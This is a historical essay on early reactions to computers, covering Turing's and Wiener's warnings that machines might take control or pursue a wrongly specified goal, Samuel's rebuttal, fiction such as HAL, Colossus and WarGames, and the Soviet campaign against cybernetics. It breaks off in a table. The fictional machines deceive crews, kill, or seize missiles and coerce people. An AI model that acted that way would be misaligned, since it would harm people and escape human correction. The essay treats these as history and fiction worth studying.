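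The oration influenced this part of the paper. In his copy, Turing marked the list of demands that The Times had printed and a passage describing Descartes's proposal to distinguish people from machines by conversation. Gonçalves also credits Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who debated with Turing at a Manchester seminar in October 1949, with turning Turing away from chess as a test of intelligence. That claim is less certain, since the evidence for Polanyi's view of chess comes mainly from a book he published nine years later. According to Turing's friend Robin Gandy, Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda" to make philosophers, mathematicians and scientists take machine intelligence seriously. The opposition of worried colleagues thus changed how Turing argued for his subject, but there is no sign that he lost money or machine time because of it.

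### Machines in control

Some British newspapers went well beyond Jefferson. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes journalists from the late 1940s and early 1950s who predicted that the "controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that people would end up as "degenerate serfs". One writer thought that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant, and another that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". These predictions express real fear and are far more alarming than anything in the American headlines of 1946. But the essay doesn't name the newspapers or count the articles, so the quotations show only that such predictions were published, not how common they were.

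In July 1949 a writer in The Spectator (1949) still marveled that EDSAC, the new Cambridge machine, could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a two-hundredth of a second. The writer also relayed a warning that the machine was "not a mechanical brain".

Turing himself made an alarming prediction in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk that Gonçalves identifies as a BBC broadcast of about 1951. He asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible, then considered the consequences. Intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but Turing thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage,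 people would "have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff". The Oxford University Press essay presents Turing as a satirist of both hopes and fears, and cites his description of the danger as "remote". The essay omits the rest of that sentence, from the other 1951 talk, in which Turing called the danger "not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly cause anxiety. Gonçalves argues that the jokes had a serious purpose, because Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, including in an official laboratory report.

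A private conversation supports Gonçalves. Newman's wife, Lyn Irvine, remembered sitting in their garden in about 1949 while Newman and Turing discussed the Manchester machine's future. She was hardly following until Turing said he supposed that, once the machine had got that far, "we shan't know how it does it." The remark sent a shiver down her back. She published the memory ten years later, so the words may not be exact, but Turing was speaking privately and had no newspaper readers to shock. He seems to have been joking about the pride of intellectuals but serious about the possibility.

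### What BBC listeners heard

Most of the other scientists who spoke on the radio tried to make computers sound less remarkable. The BBC broadcast 24 programs on computers and related subjects between 1946 and the end of 1956. Few recordings survive, so Jones worked from the BBC's transcripts. The best-known programs were five talks in May and June 1951 by Hartree, Newman, Turing, the engineer Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes, who had designed EDSAC. Jones found "repeated reassurances" in these talks that the work was unlikely to lead to electronic brains, with Turing as the exception.

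The usual method was to explain how the machines worked. Hartree told listeners that a computer carried out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", even when it modified them. Newman, despite his doubts about Lovelace, said that a machine obeyed an instruction exactly as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if set the other. A year earlier the physicist Donald MacKay had explained binary numbers and storage, and added that a computer had no imagination or opinions of its own.

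The zoologist John Young took the opposite approach in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 1950, evidently seeing the comparison between machines and brains as useful for research. He thought the latest calculating machines offered hints about how an octopus decides to swim toward a crab and away from a shark.

The passages Jones quotes as "reassurances" read more like corrections of a mistake than attempts to calm a frightened audience. Hartree made the same point in 1946, 1949 and 1951, which suggests that he was stating a settled opinion rather than reacting to a scare. Norbert Wiener, who spoke about unemployment in April 1951, is the only speaker Jones knows of who discussed what computers might do to society.

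The five talks also reached few people. They went out on the Third Programme, an intellectual service that attracted about 1 percent of BBC radio listeners, and a typical broadcast had an audience of around 90,000. Jones found one review of Turing's talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine The Listener. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine, "not, however, because it frightens me", but because he thought it misused the word "think". One reviewer can't represent the whole audience, but his reaction shows that people could reject the electronic brain without fearing it.

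### Why ACE was late

If public alarm held back any British computer, it was most likely ACE, because it attracted so much publicity and then fell behind. Turing completed his design at the end of 1945, and the National Physical Laboratory accepted it in March 1946. But the laboratory's first working version, the Pilot ACE, did not run a program until May 10, 1950, when Manchester and Cambridge were already running computers.

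Darwin, who ran the laboratory, knew about the public excitement, since he had written to The Times and spoken on the radio in response to it. Yet historians attribute the delay to other causes. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain*, by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, describes practical obstacles. The design needed at least 6 kilobytes of storage, which seemed far too ambitious at the time. Turing had counted on the Post Office engineers who had built Colossus, a wartime codebreaking computer, but they couldn't start quickly. Because the codebreaking was secret, he couldn't cite his experience of it, so he appeared to be a purely theoretical mathematician.

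Management made things worse in 1947, when Darwin stopped work on the Test Assembly, a small version of ACE that members of Turing's group had begun building early that year. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, blame "inept management" and believe that the Test Assembly would probably have become the world's first working electronic stored-program computer. Turing resigned in 1948. The project went ahead after a change of management. The Pilot ACE had only a few percent of the memory Turing had wanted, but it was for some time the fastest computer in the world.

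The dates also count against fear as an explanation. The newspaper excitement of November 1946 did not keep Turing's group from starting the Test Assembly a few months later. The press judged ACE "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" only after the laboratory had built the pilot model and put it on display.

Manchester's progress suggests that alarm did not slow British computing. The university's machine was at the center of the 1949 quarrel, and the machine's best-known critic was a professor there, so alarm should have hurt Manchester at least as much as the National Physical Laboratory. But Manchester's engineers ran their first program in June 1948, and in February 1951 the university installed a Ferranti computer, the first of a commercial line. Turing's design was also possible to build. Two former Colossus engineers, William Chandler and Allen Coombs, completed a large computer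 based on it, MOSAIC, which ran its first program in 1952 or early 1953 and later did secret air-defense work.

Darwin may have had less reason to hurry because he expected little demand. In 1946 he thought it "very possible" that one machine could solve all the problems the whole country would bring to it. English Electric later sold more than 30 copies of the production version.

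## Scientists' warnings and fiction about machines in control, 1947–1983

Unlike most of the scientists on British radio, the Americans Edmund Berkeley and Norbert Wiener thought people should worry about computers, though both admired the machines. Berkeley feared the people who might get hold of computers. By 1960 Wiener feared that even well-meaning people would fail to correct a computer in time.

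### Berkeley's plan for inspecting computers

Berkeley closed *Giant Brains* with a chapter on how society might control thinking machines, and told readers to skip it if they found it out of place in a scientific book. He thought it too narrow to call a machine that only thinks harmless on the grounds that it produces only an arrangement of marks. People build such machines to act on the results. A guided missile, for example, carries a mechanical brain only so that it can reach its target. He used the term "robot machine" for the combination of a machine that thinks and a machine that acts.

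Berkeley took his first examples of danger from fiction: Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot". He called both warnings, then tried to separate real dangers from imagined ones. He doubted that robot machines would ever threaten people of their own free will, but he thought the danger would become great "as soon as antisocial human beings have access to the controls". Scientists had already used mechanical brains on problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles, and he expected automatic gunfire control to matter even more in the next war than in the last.

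The other danger he saw was unemployment. His example was a vending machine that held 96 books and sold any of 15 titles for a quarter, and he asked readers whether they could feel the breath of the robot salesman on their backs. The example was poor because the customer chose the book by hand and the machine needed no brain. He made a better general argument that once automatic controls run automatic machinery, a factory may need as few people as a hydroelectric plant, where one watchman is usually enough. Employees would then have to ask what to do when a machine made years of skill worthless, and businessmen would have to ask who would buy their goods if half their customers had lost their jobs.

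Berkeley worked out his controls on the assumption that people were reasonable, and admitted that they mostly weren't. They came to four proposals:

- Private owners would keep most robot machines under public regulation, as they did railroads, banks and airlines.
- The Department of Defense would closely control guided missiles and automatic gunfire.
- An international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, would inspect dangerous robot machines everywhere. Because giant brains could help to design weapons of mass destruction, its inspectors would also look at the problems people were solving on them.
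- Inventors and society would share the profits. Society's share would help people who lost their jobs, lower prices and pay for research.

He pointed to the war as evidence that there would be something to share. Between 1939 and 1943 the American index of industrial production more than doubled, from 109 to 239, while employment rose by about a sixth, from 45 million to 52.5 million.

Inspecting computations was Berkeley's most original idea and probably the hardest to carry out. He thought inspectors could find weapons factories by looking for the manufacturing skill they required, but a calculation is easier to disguise. In 1949 the world had so few large computers that inspectors could conceivably have visited them all. But an inspector who found a machine working through tables of pressures and temperatures would have to decide whether they described a bomb or a boiler, and Berkeley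 didn't explain how.

He spent more pages on the obstacles, which he listed as ignorance, prejudice and a narrow point of view. He described prejudice as an infectious disease of the mind that a patient friend could cure by listening. He wanted a public body with "some measure of control", and imagined an Atomic Energy Commission, a Bacterial Defense Commission, a Mental Health Commission and a Robot Machine Commission "all rolled into one". But he could think of no organized group with both the strength and the vision to solve the problem. He wrote that the United Nations might have some of the vision but didn't have the power.

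Congress had put atomic energy under a public commission in 1946, so Berkeley had a working model for part of his plan, but it set up no such commission for computers. In 1955 Berkeley told his Harvard classmates in a reunion report that he no longer spoke out as freely as he used to, because of Senator Joseph McCarthy and others who promoted "guilt by association". He was writing about his social and political views in general, so the remark doesn't show that he gave up his ideas about computers.

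### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener named the new field of cybernetics in 1948, in a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949, the year he warned the union leader Walter Reuther about automatic factories, he drafted an article for The New York Times. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked them to do "and not what we ought to ask them to do". According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor rejected two drafts and asked Wiener to combine them, but he declined.

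A fuller version reached scientists eleven years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began with an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does. This was the obedient-machine argument with an added claim that people would stay in control. Wiener wanted to reject it entirely, and his main evidence was a checkers-playing program.

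Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the best-known program of this kind. A simplified version shows how such a program can learn. It scores each position it could reach by multiplying several factors by weights and adding the results. Suppose the factors are pieces gained, with a weight of 10, and freedom of movement, with a weight of 1. Move A wins one piece but loses three units of movement, so it scores 10 − 3 = 7. Move B wins no pieces but gains two units of movement, so it scores 2, and the program plays A. If the program then changes the weights to 4 and 2 based on its record of past games, A scores 4 − 6 = −2 and B scores 4, so it plays B. The programmer chose both factors and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but did not program the preference for B.

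In his paper on the program, Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after only 8 or 10 hours of playing. He had to supply the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but he didn't specify their weights or which ones helped a player and which hurt. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

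He allowed that people could perhaps, in principle, make sense of any machine's behavior sooner or later, but he worried that they would do so too late. A computer works much faster than a person, so its operators may understand what it did only after it has finished. By the time a driver has seen a wall and begun to brake, he wrote, the car may already have run into it.

Wiener explained that an off switch might not help, because people might lack the information they needed to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position.

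If nobody can count on correcting a machine while it runs, its users have to get its purpose right beforehand. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

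Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war, in which he thought people would probably use learning machines to decide when to push the button. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them. The programmers would have to use war games, and a game needs rules for deciding who has won. If the rules gave a point for each enemy city destroyed and took none away for a city lost, a war that destroyed ten cities on each side would score 10, while peace would score 0. Wiener warned that a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine was the one they really wanted and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

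The danger Wiener described requires both a mistaken purpose and a machine too fast for anyone to notice the mistake in time. A slow machine with a badly chosen purpose does limited harm because its owner sees the bottles piling up. If the purpose is exactly right, the machine doesn't need correcting, however fast it runs.

Wiener weakened his case by comparing machines to slaves. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two don't go together, so a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman master. But a slave has wishes of his own from the start. Wiener doesn't attribute wishes to machines anywhere else in the article, and he didn't need to for his point about the bottles.

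### Samuel's reply

Samuel published a refutation in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Freethink quotes. He argued that a machine didn't work by magic, had no will, and, contrary to Wiener, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The same year, a newspaper ran the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". IBM, Samuel's employer, sold computers and so had an interest in reassuring people. But Samuel also understood how a learning program worked far better than Wiener did.

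Samuel explained his position at more length to Fortune magazine. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel's program now beat its creator consistently. Samuel said it won without using any information or technique that a person couldn't know. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected programs that changed their own rules, and even programs that would enable one machine to design a more powerful one. But he said somebody would always have to show the machine how to proceed, and that this would take more understanding than the machine had.

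Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night, because so little was known about how the brain's cells connect. The article also included others' estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The arithmetic looks wrong, because Burck's figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would bring the cost to about $10.5 billion, less than half of what the United States spent sending astronauts to the moon. The cost was therefore a much weaker reason for reassurance than the lack of knowledge about how the brain's cells connect.

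Samuel was right that a computer has no will, but that point applies only to Wiener's remarks about slaves. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another of Wiener's examples, nearly drowns the boy because it keeps doing what he told it to. The genie comparison was likewise mostly about being taken literally.

Samuel's own checkers program supports Wiener's view that a machine can produce something new. Its play did follow from the rules, the learning method and the games, so in that sense Samuel had put everything in. But he hadn't known the correct weights, so he couldn't have used them to win games himself. He understood how the program learned better than he understood the checkers it played. His claim that a machine's instructor must have the higher understanding therefore holds for the learning method but not for the skill the machine learns.

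Wiener exaggerated when he said Samuel's checkers program had escaped from its maker's control. Samuel lost some games to it, but he still chose the factors it used and could stop the machine at any time without harming anyone. The two men had little to dispute about speed, since Samuel himself said the program did in seconds analysis that would take a person years.

Samuel based his reassurance on his checkers program, which could not settle the most important question, that of purpose. The rules of checkers define winning exactly, so the machine pursues what the programmer wants, and Wiener's worst danger can't arise. In a war or a business, somebody has to decide what counts as winning, and may decide badly.

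The two men's views were in some ways closer than their quarrel suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Letting machines become smarter than people, he said, would be suicide and not assassination. He thought people used computers intelligently in about 10 percent of cases. Asked whether machines might learn more than people, he answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He was harsher about nuclear planning, because nobody had experience of nuclear war and so nobody was an expert in it. He wanted computers to work out what would happen if someone pushed the button in different circumstances, and to show when not to push it.

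Wiener died the next month. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a much calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He accused Wiener of developing "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation in later life and judged the fears "largely unjustified". Yet Samuel also quoted a sentence from the 1952 paper in which Wiener had already attributed the danger to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not to any independent will of the machine. That was still the center of Wiener's argument in 1960, but his opinion of the machines had changed. In 1952, as Samuel pointed out, he had greatly underestimated what computers would be able to do.

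Samuel could fairly say in 1981 that the predicted disasters had not happened. This is some evidence against Wiener, but less than it seems, because by then people had given few learning machines control over anything important.

### Whether anyone acted on the warnings

Wiener was too prominent for officials to ignore easily. He had just received the National Medal of Science at the White House when he gave his 1964 interview, and newspapers reported his warnings. He was well enough known by 1961 for the comic poet Felicia Lamport to write that scientists feared the machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners". Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, cites the poem as a sign of widespread "Frankenstein's fear". The poem shows that readers recognized the fear, but it doesn't show how many shared it.

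Companies kept buying computers. According to Hong, American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Wiener thought the knowledge was irreversible, like the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, though he said people had more than once held back from using a new invention. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told the same magazine that trying to stop computers was like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people should instead build dams and waterworks to control the flow.

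The warnings may have influenced military planning, but the evidence is slight. In 1964 Burck discussed a recent article in Science by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who warned that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide. Burck complained that such warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition", but added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed. He didn't say who had prompted them. Wiener may have, but missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour gave the officers who worked with them enough reason to study the problem anyway.

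### Novelists and the machines they knew

Some fiction writers reached Wiener's conclusion before he published it. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction printed in July 1947, mechanical servants have orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They do this so thoroughly that they forbid driving, sharp tools and most hobbies, and they operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. No one built the servants to be cruel, but their orders leave out most of what makes life worth living, and nobody can now change them.

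Williamson later traced the story to the atomic bomb and the feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. Computers were a convenient way to express that feeling. The story is also easy to read as a response to the headlines about ENIAC, because it appeared seventeen months after the machine's debut and a central electronic brain directs the servants.

Isaac Asimov began writing about robots before the public had heard of electronic brains, and he stated his three laws of robotics in "Runaround" in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers, and he meant the laws as a safety device, like the guard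 on a saw.

But Asimov got his plots from the unforeseen results of his robots' laws. In "Runaround", a man on Mercury casually sends a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The builders of this expensive robot have strengthened its drive to protect itself, so at a certain distance from the pool that drive exactly balances its drive to obey the casual order. The robot circles the pool while the men who need the selenium are in danger of dying. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that manage the world economy quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence, because they calculate that any harm to themselves would harm humanity. By then the machines are in control, and Asimov's heroine thinks this may be good.

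Asimov's stories encouraged some of the people who built machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that after reading "Runaround" he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. Joseph Engelberger, whose company sold the first industrial robots, also credited Asimov's stories as an influence. Both men were looking back after long careers and may have simplified what happened, but neither had an obvious reason to make up the influence.

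Kurt Vonnegut saw real automation more closely than Williamson or Asimov did. He worked in public relations for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 until the start of 1951. In a 1973 interview, he recalled a computer-operated milling machine for cutting turbine blades, and engineers who foresaw all kinds of machines run by "little boxes". He said he wrote his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), in response.

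In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, engineers have recorded a master machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes without him. General Electric's engineers had developed a similar system in the late 1940s. A giant computer called EPICAC decides how much of everything the country should make, while most people have a choice between the army and public works. Vonnegut's characters also discuss Wiener by name and credit him with the warning that machines would devalue mental work. The novel is good evidence that existing machines and a scientist's warning influenced a novelist. Evidence that the novel influenced engineers or scientists in turn is harder to find. General Electric went on developing automatic machine tools, and the book sold modestly at first.

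### Computer companies in Hollywood

Computer manufacturers had little control over what novelists wrote, but filmmakers wanted their help. The comedy *Desk Set* (1957) opens with an acknowledgment of IBM's assistance. Katharine Hepburn plays the head of a television network's reference library, and Spencer Tracy plays the engineer who installs a computer there called EMERAC. Her staff assume that they will lose their jobs, and another EMERAC in the payroll department mistakenly sends dismissal notices to the whole company. The librarians eventually learn that the network never planned to replace them and that the machine will do only the tedious work.

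The worried librarians in the film *Desk Set* came from William Marchant's 1955 Broadway play, though the film's message was very close to what IBM was telling its customers at the time. IBM chose to associate its name with a story about technological unemployment that ended happily. IBM's credit in the film doesn't show whether the company had any say in the ending.

IBM had more to lose from *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Its staff advised the production on computers, and its logo appears on some of the equipment in the film. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with the director Stanley Kubrick, had heard an IBM computer at Bell Laboratories sing "Daisy Bell" in the early 1960s. In the film, the computer HAL kills all but one of the crew and sings the same song as the surviving astronaut disconnects it. In Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because its controllers have ordered it to hide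 the mission's purpose from the astronauts, which conflicts with its basic task of processing information accurately.

In August 1966 Kubrick wrote to an associate, Roger Caras, to ask whether IBM knew that a psychotic computer was one of the main themes of the film, because he didn't want the company to feel that he had swindled it. Caras replied that IBM knew and had no objection, so long as the film didn't connect the company's name with the equipment failure. The letters are a rare contemporary record of a computer company's response to a frightening story. Clarke always denied that he had formed the name HAL by moving each letter of IBM back one place in the alphabet.

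*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. In the story, Americans hand control of their nuclear missiles to a computer deliberately designed so that no one can interfere with it. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to force people to obey. Hong treats the film as part of a wider belief in the 1960s that technology had escaped human control, which critics such as Lewis Mumford held as firmly as any novelist. Yet Control Data Corporation, a leading maker of large computers, lent the production its equipment. Its managers evidently thought the publicity was worth having and did not expect the film to frighten off customers.

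None of this shows that an official changed a policy after seeing *Desk Set*, *2001* or *Colossus*. The best-supported effect is on how IBM handled its name. The usual example of a film that reached a government's top leaders comes from a later generation.

### WarGames and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer has learned strategy by playing games, as Wiener expected such machines to do. Officials have given it control of the missiles after too many officers failed to turn their launch keys in a test. The computer keeps trying to win and nearly starts a real war. It stops after it plays tic-tac-toe against itself, learns that neither side can win if both play well, and then tries every nuclear strategy with the same result.

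President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* reports that on June 8, 1983, Reagan put down his index cards at a White House meeting and described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

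In 1984 the White House issued a classified directive, NSDD-145, titled National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security, according to the Modern War Institute. According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist who writes about the military, Vessey had given Reagan's question to Donald Latham, who later became the directive's main author. Latham was a Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency, the government's eavesdropping and codebreaking service.

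The case is the strongest in this history of fiction and computers, but it falls short of proof. MEL Magazine, New America and the Modern War Institute all rely on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* for the story, so their agreement adds little. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's call for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting government systems, but a policy could include that line whether or not a film prompted it. A memo from 1983 or 1984 in which Latham or Vessey gave the president's question as the reason for the directive would settle the matter.

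Latham might well have wanted the directive even without *WarGames*. He had been an analyst at the National Security Agency, and the directive put that agency in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. Specialists had also known about the weakness for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had described it publicly in 1967, and the film's screenwriters consulted him. Most likely, the film led a president to ask about a problem that experts already understood, and his interest helped one of them to act.

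According to New America, Reagan asked whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers, as the teenager does in the film. The directive also dealt with intruders, but not with the film's other danger, a learning machine that pursues the wrong goal with real missiles. The policy was closer to Berkeley's fear of antisocial people at the controls than to Wiener's concerns.

In a 1984 report on the first federal computer crime law, a House committee also described *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. The report dates from the time, but it shows only that the committee used the film as an illustration. The directive met opposition because of a different fear. The law barred the National Security Agency from spying on Americans, and Representative Jack Brooks of Texas did not want a secret presidential order to make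 that ban less clear. According to Kaplan, Brooks sponsored a law that overrode the directive, and Congress passed it.

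## The Soviet campaign against cybernetics, 1950–1961

In the Soviet Union, hostility to thinking machines became official doctrine for several years, whereas American and British critics of the electronic brain expressed their own views. Soviet critics attacked Wiener's cybernetics, especially its comparisons between computers and brains, while their government was secretly building computers as fast as it could.

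The Communist Party expected Soviet scientists to "overtake and surpass" Western science, above all in weapons research, and also to "criticize and destroy" it for its ideological errors, as the historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (2001). These duties were hard to reconcile. Engineers risked being accused of "kowtowing" to the West if they copied an American design, but might seem to be deliberately holding Soviet science back if they ignored it.

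### From a magazine cover to a dictionary

The campaign began with Time's January 1950 cover, which showed the Mark III computer in uniform. In May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Literary Gazette in Moscow, answered it with an article called "Mark III, a Calculator". He ridiculed the capitalists' "sweet dream" of replacing workers and soldiers, who might refuse to serve them, with obedient robots. Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill, and that Agapov took everything he knew about cybernetics from that issue of Time. According to T-invariant (2023), Agapov never used the word "cybernetics" and admitted that he knew "no details" about Wiener, whom he described as old, fleshy and a cigar smoker.

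Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book *Cybernetics* from general use. In 1951 the psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who hadn't read the book either, attacked Wiener in a collection titled *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*. Wiener had warned about the devaluing of the human brain to criticize a society based on buying and selling, but Iaroshevskii treated the warning as if Wiener wanted this to happen. He wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" had concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated.

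The Literary Gazette then published "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists", which Burda's *How cybernetics ceased to be a pseudoscience* dates to April 5, 1952. Articles with titles such as "The Science of Modern Slaveholders" followed.

The best-known attack, "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", appeared in the journal Problems of Philosophy in October 1953, seven months after Stalin's death. Its author, who signed himself "Materialist", was the only critic to quote Wiener's book directly. He called cybernetics "mechanicism turning into idealism". Both terms were accusations in dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy. A mechanist overlooked the difference between living things and machines, while an idealist believed in things that weren't material, as Wiener seemed to do when he wrote that information was neither matter nor energy. Burda also quotes Materialist's claim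 that "robots — and only robots — suit" the imperialists, since robots would never threaten their rule.

In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* included an entry on cybernetics that begins with the words "a reactionary pseudoscience" and describes an imperialist plan to replace "living, thinking man, fighting for his interests, by a machine" (translated in Benjamin Peters, *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, 2012). In 1953 a left-wing French review had printed an article similar to Materialist's, according to a note in Kolman's *Co je to kybernetika* (1956), the Czech version of an article from the later defense of cybernetics.

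### Whether anyone was afraid

Soviet critics named harms and victims much more readily than American headline writers had in 1946. They wrote about workers who would lose their jobs and robot armies that would put down strikes. But they blamed these harms on capitalists and presented them as something Americans ought to fear. They assured readers that under socialism the same machines would free people from "dirty" mental labor. Nobody appears to have recorded what Soviet readers felt, and no opinion poll or collection of letters shows that they were worried about computers.

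The best evidence against fear as the cause of the campaign is that Soviet ideologists attacked other sciences in much the same language during the same years. They attacked genetics, relativity, quantum mechanics and Linus Pauling's theory of chemical bonds, though no one expected these theories to take office workers' jobs. Peters concludes that the campaign was far more anti-American than anti-cybernetic. He quotes the information theorist Ilia Novik, who remembered that some critics attacked cybernetics with "indifference and even fatigue".

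Historians disagree about whether anyone ordered the attacks. On *History of cybernetics*, a page of summaries of his work, Gerovitch treats them as a spontaneous product of Cold War propaganda, with each writer repeating and enlarging what the last had written. Valery Shilov, in *Reefs of Myths* (2014), puts more weight on ideologists who claimed authority over every field of thought. Although only about ten attacks were published, he regards them as a directive from the Party's ideological organs.

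Alexander Krushanov argues in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR* (2021) that there was no organized persecution. He points out that in 1953 Stalin was dead and his successors were fighting for power, so nobody could order a national campaign against cybernetics. He suspects that the new editor of Problems of Philosophy wanted to mark his arrival with something noticeable. This may explain Materialist's article, but it can't explain what happened between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin was alive. Krushanov also works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow and is defending Soviet philosophers from an old charge.

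There is no direct evidence that Stalin took part. Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Party's science department, later recalled that Stalin had never opposed cybernetics and had done all he could to advance computers. Gerovitch's explanation fits the beginning of the campaign best, because Agapov was plainly working from a magazine and not from instructions. But journalists had no power to remove books from libraries. The Party demanded attacks on American thought in general, writers found their own examples, and officials enforced the result. The campaign was therefore still driven by ideology from above, even if nobody at the top chose cybernetics as a target.

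### The forbidden comparison

The critics condemned the comparison of machines with minds and its use in biology, psychology and the study of society. They did not object to computers that did scientific calculations or ran factory equipment, and they called the invention of the computer a "real scientific and technical achievement".

Computer specialists therefore let the philosophers have cybernetics and presented their own work as plain engineering. This took some care with words:

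| Suspect term | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Memory | Storage |
| Information | Data |
| Servomechanism | Tracking device |
| Mathematical theory of communication | Statistical theory of electrical signal transmission |

In 1951 a colleague advised Sergei Lebedev, who was building the first Soviet stored-program computer in Kiev, to avoid even the term "logical operations", because logic belonged to philosophers. The editor of the 1952 Russian edition of the American book *High-Speed Computing Devices* announced that he had removed its "dubious analogies between people and machines".

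The campaign's effect on vocabulary is documented. One Soviet scientist explained that he favored replacing "memory" with "storage" because "storage" would have the same meaning but would not allow the analogies that Wiener and others had drawn. Without his explanation, the change would prove little, because British engineers spoke of a computer's "store" without any political reason.

It is harder to tell whether the engineers privately agreed with the critics. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called the Western habit of comparing computers with brains "totally absurd". Because the report was secret, they had no public to reassure, but they still had officials to satisfy. Paul Armer, an American computer specialist at the RAND Corporation who visited the Soviet Union in 1959, reported that Lebedev used the obedient-machine argument, so Lebedev may simply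 have agreed with Hartree.

Two of the builders of Lebedev's machine, Shkabara and Dashevskii, published denunciations of Wiener alongside praise for their own research, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. Krushanov repeats a story that Shkabara, Lebedev's deputy, wrote the 1954 dictionary entry, the most famous attack on cybernetics, and suggested that Lebedev sign it. The story comes from an anonymous informant quoted in another historian's book, so it is little better than rumor.

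### The machines built during the campaign

Soviet engineers finished four important computers between 1951 and 1955.

| Machine | Builders | In use | Main early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | Lebedev's group in Kiev | December 1951 | Mathematicians working on nuclear weapons and missiles |
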